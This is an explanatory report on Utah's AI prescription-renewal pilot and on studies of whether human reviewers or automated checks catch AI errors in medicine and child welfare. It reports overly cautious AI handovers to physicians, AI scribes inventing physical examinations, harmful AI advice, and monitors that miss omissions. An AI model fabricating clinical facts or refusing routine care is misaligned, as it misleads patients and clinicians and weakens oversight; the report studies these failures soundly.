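Several of its safeguards are fixed limits. Under the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI may renew a drug only if it is on an approved list and a licensed clinician has prescribed it before. Each renewal is for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

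The list includes common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, along with birth control pills and inhalers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the list includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which can both raise potassium, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians set with blood tests.

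The request also goes to a physician if information conflicts, the case is more complex than set thresholds allow, or there are signs of a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician too. But if the AI cannot match the name on the bottle to the patient, it gives her an email address for technical support instead. That keeps a prescription from going to the wrong person, but it leaves a patient who has recently changed her name without tablets or a physician. A second language model also checks all conversations for mistakes, so every case would still get some inspection after physicians stopped reading them all.

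The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Which decisions physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Published accounts of these terms differ. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* gives about 190 drugs, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191, and Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 192. The signed agreement has 192 numbered entries. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, leaving 190 if nothing else has changed. Fierce Healthcare also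 describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for those 1,000 patients.

The signed agreement set the threshold for moving to phase two at 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that each group of medicines moves separately, once patients have received 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The old rule could have ended advance review of blood thinners after 250 patients who had mostly renewed tablets for blood pressure and cholesterol. The drug list has nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class has moved to phase two, and the blood thinners, with only five entries, may stay in phase one for a long time.

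### How much evidence each phase provides

If physicians check 250 renewals in one group and find none that is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If they check another 1,000 and again find none, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%. The statistical argument for phase two is that it collects four times as much evidence as phase one. It does this without making patients wait, but a patient may have taken the wrong tablets before anyone reads her case.

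Sampling is a weak way to find rare errors. If the service handled 2,000 renewals a month and 2 were dangerous, a 10% sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample about a 10% chance. The agreement adds a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to physicians, but that analysis cannot find dangerous cases the AI handled itself. In phase three, patients would therefore depend mostly on the fixed limits, the triggers, the second model and the pharmacist.

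All of these figures depend on the AI staying the same and the reviewing physicians recognising every dangerous renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, using what it learns from overly cautious decisions. After such a change, the earlier reviews would be of a different system. A state could then return each group of medicines to phase one.

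### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the handovers appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The table converts these percentages into counts per 100 requests.

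| What the AI did | What the first physician concluded | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 6 |
| Passed the case on | The handover was appropriate | 19 |
| Passed the case on | The handover was overly cautious | 9 |

The first physicians judged that about 26 of every 100 requests needed a person's attention, and the triggers had flagged about three-quarters of those. A random selection of 28 of every 100 requests would have included only 28% of the requests that needed attention, so the triggers did about 2.7 times as well as chance. That is close to the threefold advantage assumed for the invented service. But Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

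The state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. The counts support waiting, because making the system less cautious might spare 9 in every 100 patients an unnecessary handover but could also add to the 6 whose cases the AI should perhaps have passed on and did not.

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. The published results also include a higher figure that counts both opinions: at least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the AI's recommendations. The AI made 72 recommendations per 100 requests, so at least one physician supported about 70 of them, and neither would approve the remaining 2 or so as they stood.

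This second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only the recommendations that the first physician had questioned and not the 66 that the first physician had approved. If second physicians had also read those 66 and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 60 of the 72, or 83%.

The disagreement one would expect between reviewers, to which Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97%, explains only part of that gap. Second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the questioned cases. If the first physicians' objections had been only differences of taste, second physicians should have approved around 91% of these cases, as physicians did in general. Many of the objections probably concerned harder cases, although the first physician's doubts may have influenced any second physician who knew about them.

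### Why agreement is not accuracy

The same agreement rate can result from very different numbers of errors. Suppose 6 of the 72 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch all 6. They agree with 66, or 92%. Now suppose 12 are wrong and the reviewers catch half of them. They again agree with 66, but 6 of those are wrong renewals that go to the pharmacy.

The Utah reviewers had reasons to agree with the AI. They were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results before it can move to the next phase. They could also see the AI's recommendation as they reviewed each case, which can lead to automation bias. And they used the information the AI had collected to judge whether renewal was appropriate, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about.

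In a fairer test, outside physicians would decide a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer. The test would also compare some of those patients' interviews with a full medical record or a new blood test. Stanford Law School noted in March that Utah had no plans for independent evaluation, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the state's office has since started an independent review.

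The safety record has a similar weakness. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. In its analyses of cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These results are reassuring about the whole arrangement, but a physician had authorised every prescription, so they provide little evidence of how the AI would perform without one.

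The office also had little evidence of benefits at that point, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

### When one safeguard excuses another

In April 2026, the state took one day to refuse the Utah Medical Licensing Board's request to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the service already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. It added that officials used an established risk score to examine disagreements between the AI and physicians, could cancel the pilot at any time, and would require phase one to be consistently safe before allowing phase two. Officials invited the board to examine the data with them, and the two sides later set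 up a joint working group.

This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which prescriptions would go out before any physician had looked at them. The agreement uses how often the system matches physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, so the board could not tell what "consistent safety" would mean in practice.

The office used the same reasoning in its May memorandum when it considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. A full record could show things missing from Surescripts, such as falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office conceded that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

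The office still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and ask those who declined why. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and requiring records or a visit could shut out the people the service is meant to help. The office also pointed out that other prescribers often work with little information. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines based on pharmacy records alone, and busy clinics approve renewals in batches.

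Two of the office's other reasons were that the drug list already excluded the riskiest medicines and that a physician reviewed every renewal. The second holds only during phase one. If the pilot moves past that phase, the office will have relaxed the records requirement partly because of a review that no longer takes place before release. Anyone who combines safeguards faces this danger, because each one makes it easier to argue that another can be weaker. A regulator can guard against it by reconsidering the medical records requirement before each phase, as if physician review before release had already ended.

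The memorandum did propose stricter conditions for some drugs. Patients on three blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and new painkillers before each renewal, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit after about 90 days and further reviews twice a year. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disrupt the body's salt levels, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

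These proposals show the combination at its most useful. The office removed flecainide altogether. For the blood thinners, which are also dangerous to stop suddenly, it preferred conditions that bring in a physician at set times. It set no such condition for lisinopril, although a rule about recent potassium results would work the same way.

### Later pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, which could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had started by 8 October, when ASCO AI in Oncology published *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

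The third company, Nolla Health, had started. Its AI goes further than Doctronic's because it issues first prescriptions, for acne, and its fixed limits are correspondingly tight. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and the system blocks or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the cases at the end of the day. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

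The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes somewhat different stages for pilots of this kind. At first, two independent physicians approve each prescription. Reviews then take place weekly, and in the final stage monthly checks cover at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no missed hard stops, across hundreds of cases. The Doctronic agreement has no such threshold. A severe injury or critical failure sends the service back to full physician review.

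Whether Doctronic would pass a 95% agreement test depends on how the state measures agreement, because its result was 91% by one measure and 97% by another. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, which would pass narrowly. A state that sets such a pass mark should specify who the reviewers are, whether they see the AI's answer first, and whether a second opinion can overrule an objection.

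Outside evaluators could supply some of that independence. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah introduced them alongside the new pilots, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that evaluators it has approved will vet future proposals. The office's agreement with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows auditors vetted by the office to receive patdients' data with identities removed. The auditors can use this data to check the company's statistics and look for missed hard stops. But without names they cannot phone patients, so they would struggle to find facts that the AI never recorded.

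Nolla's agreement also bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Doctronic's terms had included such a disclaimer, and the office's May memorandum proposed removing it. Liability gives a company a reason to keep its safeguards working once the state's reviewers check only a sample of cases.

The Doctronic pilot had not reached that point by 4 November 2026, ten months after its launch, when Tanner reported that it was still in its initial phase. The agreement's original twelve months had run out in October, so the state has presumably extended it. Utah has tried Doctronic's fixed limits and triggers only with a physician reviewing every prescription, and the g-AMIE trial also had physicians review every case, so neither has yet tested the claim that review can safely be reduced.

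## When human reviewers catch errors that automated checks miss

A service can safely cut back physician review only if its other safeguards catch most of the errors that physicians were catching. Researchers could test an automated check by giving it and the physicians the same outputs, keeping each from seeing the other's answers, and comparing both with a right answer established separately. Each error would fall into one of four groups: caught by both, by physicians only, by the check only, or by neither. Errors that only physicians caught would no longer be caught if the service dropped human review.

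Few studies report all four groups. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) knew of no published count for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases. Two recent studies provide some of the needed data.

### Two partial counts

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 replies that a language model had drafted to Stanford Health Care patients. A physician read each draft alongside the patient's record and marked errors in five areas, including clinical reasoning, communication and privacy. An automated checker, itself a language model, did the same, but was also given up to five similar messages with the replies clinicians had sent.

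*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 213 prescriptions that physicians had written at a Chinese teaching hospital. Senior pharmacists judged 62 inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists then looked for the faulty ones, as did a small language model supplied with text from the drugs' package inserts.

| What people and the check inspected | Both | People only | Check only | Neither |
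|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AI-drafted replies (one count per area of error per draft) | 47 | 26 | 32, including false alarms | Unknown |
| 213 physicians' prescriptions, 62 of them faulty | 34 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

The Stanford study treated the physician's labels as correct. A real error that only the checker found therefore counted as a false alarm, and the number of errors both missed is unknown. The 26 errors that only the physician caught are easier to interpret. At least 18 of them involved faulty clinical reasoning, since the physician marked it in 54 drafts and the checker in 36. The physician also marked many more breaches of the clinic's usual practices. The checker flagged communication errors more often, 32 times to the physician's 16.

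The sample probably understates how much human reviewers contribute. Chen and colleagues chose about half of the drafts because the automated system had flagged them, but it flagged only about a fifth of all drafts. Ordinary traffic would contain a larger share of unflagged drafts, where only a person could find the errors.

In the prescription study, by contrast, the pharmacists caught nothing that the model missed. The task suited software because in 51 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, the drug did not fit the recorded diagnosis, which a program can detect by comparing the diagnosis with the package insert. None contained a clinically significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The pharmacists had only one or two years' experience, and more experienced reviewers might have caught more.

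The pharmacists were still useful, because the model had wrongly flagged 15 of the 151 sound prescriptions. With the model's alerts, they wrongly rejected only 5 sound prescriptions and let through one faulty one. Their accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 93.0% for the model alone and 82.6% for pharmacists alone. Counting only caught errors would have missed this benefit.

Neither count will stay valid for long. In *MEDEC* (2024), a test of finding errors in clinical notes, doctors outperformed every model, and the model that best detected whether a note contained an error was correct about 70% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so a service would need to repeat its count whenever it changed the checker.

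### Errors that leave nothing to point at

Automated checks have particular trouble with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note in each pair had a fact missing, added or altered. They tested whether eight designs of automated judge scored the flawed note below the sound one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones.

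Fox and colleagues did not give the same notes to human reviewers, but they cite an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Omissions are therefore a good candidate for errors that people catch and automated checks miss, although the physicians could have missed most errors of both kinds.

Rewording the judges' instructions did not help. Detection improved when the software first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of sound notes. The method also works only if the transcript contains the missing fact.

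Automated checks can catch more errors when they have access to the medical record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that place orders in a simulated record system. The benchmark's own grading program passed all 38 cases in which the agent skipped a laboratory check that should have come before the order. Language models given only the agent's final answer could not tell faulty work from sound work, and they flagged 56% of the sound cases. They did much better when given each step and the data that the record system returned. Combined with a rule-based checker that had the full record, they caught 97% of the planted errors.

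No people took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught the other 3%. It does suggest that some errors need a human reviewer only because designers gave the automated check too little information. A service should connect the software to the laboratory before paying physicians to look for missing blood tests.

Human reviewers can also be less sensitive than automated ones. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes, cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Those totals don't show whether the software also caught the errors the clinicians found, or how many of its additional flags were correct.

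### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The strongest field evidence for human judgment comes from child welfare and concerns an older kind of system, a statistical risk score. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. The tool used county records, including those on past welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home or referred again, and showed the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal was above a set threshold, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

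For some time, a fault caused database queries to return zeros for families that did have a history, so workers saw some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers saw and did up to December 2017.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If they had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. They seem to have had good reason to depart from it, since after a visit the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

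Workers corrected scores that were too high less consistently than scores that were too low. When the screen wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all calls with that label. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline, which may have discouraged them. It is also harder to learn from one call that a family is safe than to hear about a danger the score has missed.

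The workers had information that the faulty score did not reflect. They heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool displayed no explanation and none of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records.

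The study looked at past decisions, so the researchers could not vary these conditions to see which mattered. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. The study did not compare the workers with an automated check. A program that checked the score's inputs against the stored records might have found the false zeros much sooner, which would make them errors that both people and automated checks can catch.

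A 2022 paper by Cheng and colleagues later examined racial disparities in the same county. Soon afterwards, the county supplied corrected data, and the team repeated its calculations in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the share of children whom the county investigated and the share it would have investigated if it had relied on the score alone.

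| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The tool alone would have produced a wider gap than the workers did, whether relying on it meant investigating more families or fewer. Workers using the tool kept the gap roughly where it had been before.

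A smaller gap does not prove that the workers made fewer mistakes, because that depends on which children needed help. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate, and the team withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The measure of accuracy was also in dispute, because the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

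An algorithm can also improve people's decisions. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection outside Allegheny County, giving workers a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The Allegheny result therefore can't support a general rule that people make an algorithm's decisions fairer.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. A tool called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o during these studies, reads what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red signals are soft alerts, which the clinician has to acknowledge but may then override.

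Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with colleagues who did not, over 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. They found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in the choice of tests. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

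The same ratings show which errors the AI missed. This table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, grouped by the AI's last signal on that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Last signal red | Last signal green |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 33.6% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 30.7% |

Physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that the AI had passed. Some of these may be differences of opinion, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed about treatment errors only modestly more often than they would by chance. The colour of the signal did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, so a clinic that sent only red cases to a senior physician would find no more of these errors than if it had picked cases at random.

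The 12 safety reports that Penda's staff filed during the study show how both clinicians and the AI can fail. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians who could not see its output, so reviewers could check what it would have advised. In six cases, it raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician could not see the alert, did not notice it or did not act on it. In three others, it did not suggest anything safer. One of these involved a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, which a fixed limit could have blocked if the record showed the pregnancy. In the remaining three, the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete. Staff file these reports after something goes wrong, so the reports leave out errors that the AI missed but a clinician caught.

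Some successes need both a human reviewer and an automated check. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her find a problem she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software cannot listen to a chest, so it could not have found the defect without her.

A randomised trial then tested whether fewer recorded errors meant healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, a difference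 that could be due to chance.

Expert reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult. Part of that advantage may come from better record-keeping. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the physicians reviewing their work could judge only what they had written down. But the trial does not rule out a real benefit, because treatment failures were rare and detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

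The Kenyan studies also measured how well clinicians judge the AI's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 visits. Clinicians ignored it in 48 of these (42%), followed part of it in 42 and followed all of it in 25, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In the later trial, which used a later version of the system, experts considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but they thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians often failed to act fully on good advice.

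### When a person and an AI do better together

Combining people with AI does not reliably beat using the better of the two. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and found that, on average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better alone and to reduce it when the AI was. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis of language models in clinical medicine by Wang and colleagues, which also found no reliable advantage over the better of the two.

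The Chinese prescription study is an exception because the model outperformed the pharmacists, but the two together did better still. The model caught every faulty prescription but raised false alarms, which the pharmacists were good at dismissing. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists using a model were more accurate at finding drug-related problems than pharmacists alone (61% against 46%), but did worse on inappropriate doses. The overall differences between pharmacists, the model and the pair in that study could have been due to chance.

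The best-supported condition for useful human review is access to information that the machine lacks. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records, and the Stanford physician knew how clinics handle requests. When Chen and colleagues took away the checker's examples of past replies, the number of errors that only people caught rose from 26 to 31. Software can therefore acquire some local knowledge, but a reviewer who can phone the patient can still learn things that no record contains.

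Reviewers also need to form their own judgment. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial by Everett and colleagues in which either the clinician or the model answered first. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Even a machine checker may therefore agree too readily with an answer it has already seen.

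Feedback changed behaviour at Penda. At first, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate the software would have recorded for colleagues without it. After managers began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their peers, the rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%. But this feedback rewarded clinicians for satisfying the AI. To get better at catching its mistakes, they would also need to hear about alerts that turned out to be wrong and patients who became ill after a green signal.

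Errors that look odd to an expert should be easier to catch. In the 2024 records from Kenya, the AI read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A local clinician would probably notice both. A plausible but unsuitable drug is harder to spot, and unsuitable drugs were the most common kind of harmful advice in that study. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites an experiment in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of a model's fabrications. None of the Kenyan studies compared catch rates for odd and plausible errors, so this condition is based mostly on common sense.

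### A study that would settle it

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital audit its own cases before adopting a model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis and plan without help, the model would work from the same information, and evaluators would score both against a predefined standard. If serious harm occurs in 1% of cases, they suggest a minimum of about 1,000 cases, because even that many would be expected to include only 10 harmful ones.

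To compare the safeguards, researchers would have human reviewers and automated checks inspect the same AI outputs. In a hypothetical service with a 3% error rate, 1,000 outputs would contain about 30 errors. If reviewers caught 3 that the automated checks missed, the true share of errors that only people catch could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. With 10,000 outputs and 30 such errors among 300, the range would narrow to 7–14%. Researchers could save money by planting errors, but reviewers who see many mistakes may become more alert than they would be at work, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

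The study would need to randomly split reviewers into two groups, one that sees only the file the AI used and one that can also phone the patient or order a test. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Evaluators would establish the right answers from new interviews and tests. Several clinics and at least one benefits office would have to take part to show whether the results apply beyond one kind of work. If reviewers caught additional errors only when they could contact the patient, a service could give physicians time for phone calls instead of asking them to reread files.

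## When human reviewers let AI errors through

More time for phone calls will help only if reviewers suspect that something is wrong. Experiments with physicians, bankers and hiring staff show that reviewers often don't. They miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a medical example, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

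| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Overwork is not the only reason reviewers miss AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that automation bias occurs even when people have a single task, and that it grows as checking gets harder. People may also defer to human advice in a similar way. The same paper summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

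A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested the effect of faulty advice from a language model. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Ashoo reports scores of 90% with sound advice and 76% with faulty advice. The 14-point gap may reflect both a benefit from sound advice and harm from faulty advice, because the trial did not compare either group with physicians who had no advice.

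In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would abandon a wrong AI classification once their own results contradicted it. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but both groups responded identically. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

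| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, high / low sensitivity | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, an average physician would have given the drug to about 27 "high sensitivity" patients and seen 19 recover, and to about 17 "low sensitivity" patients and seen 12 recover. Both recovery rates are about 70%, so the physicians had the evidence they needed to reject the labels. Withholding a useful drug would have led to about 22 fewer recoveries for every 100 patients labelled "low sensitivity".

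Vinas and colleagues suggest that several processes contribute. People start by believing the AI, then give the drug mainly to patients they expect it to help, which limits what they can learn about the others. And when many patients take a drug and many recover, people credit the drug even if it does nothing. This last process can happen without any AI. Every physician in the second experiment saw the labels, so it is unclear from that experiment how many would have recognised a useless drug without them.

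The physicians came from an online panel and also knew only each patient's label and outcome. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so they may have assumed it had. Physicians who know their patients might question a label sooner.

### Drafts that read well

A reviewer of an AI-written letter has to find an error before they can reject it. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. In the simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four drafts contained planted errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions.

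The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. Some must have edited a draft without fixing its error, so counting edited drafts would overstate how many errors physicians caught. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

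Results from a working hospital are more mixed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial at a children's emergency department that compared AI-drafted discharge documents with ones that staff assembled from templates. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts analysed. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the child's record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. With so few errors, the true catch rates could plausibly be from 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations.

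That left 20 of these 44 errors in the final documents. The trial's assessors judged none of the discrepancies in the physicians' version of the record to be seriously consequential, but with 58 AI-assisted documents, the true rate of serious ones could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the others. The trial took place at one hospital, and its final analysis excluded 36 of the 153 children who entered it.

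*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured text strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. A *Nature Medicine* study provides some related evidence. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that polished explanations could mislead them, but that the effect faded sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

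Fluent text can also hide an omission, because a letter with a missing warning still reads as complete. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, says omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But as noted earlier, the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The simulation included only four faulty drafts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

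### Nothing independent to check against

Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes and found that two added a false physical examination to their notes of telephone consultations. The physician who took the call can catch the error if she reads the note carefully, but a colleague who opens it a month later can't, unless someone kept a recording.

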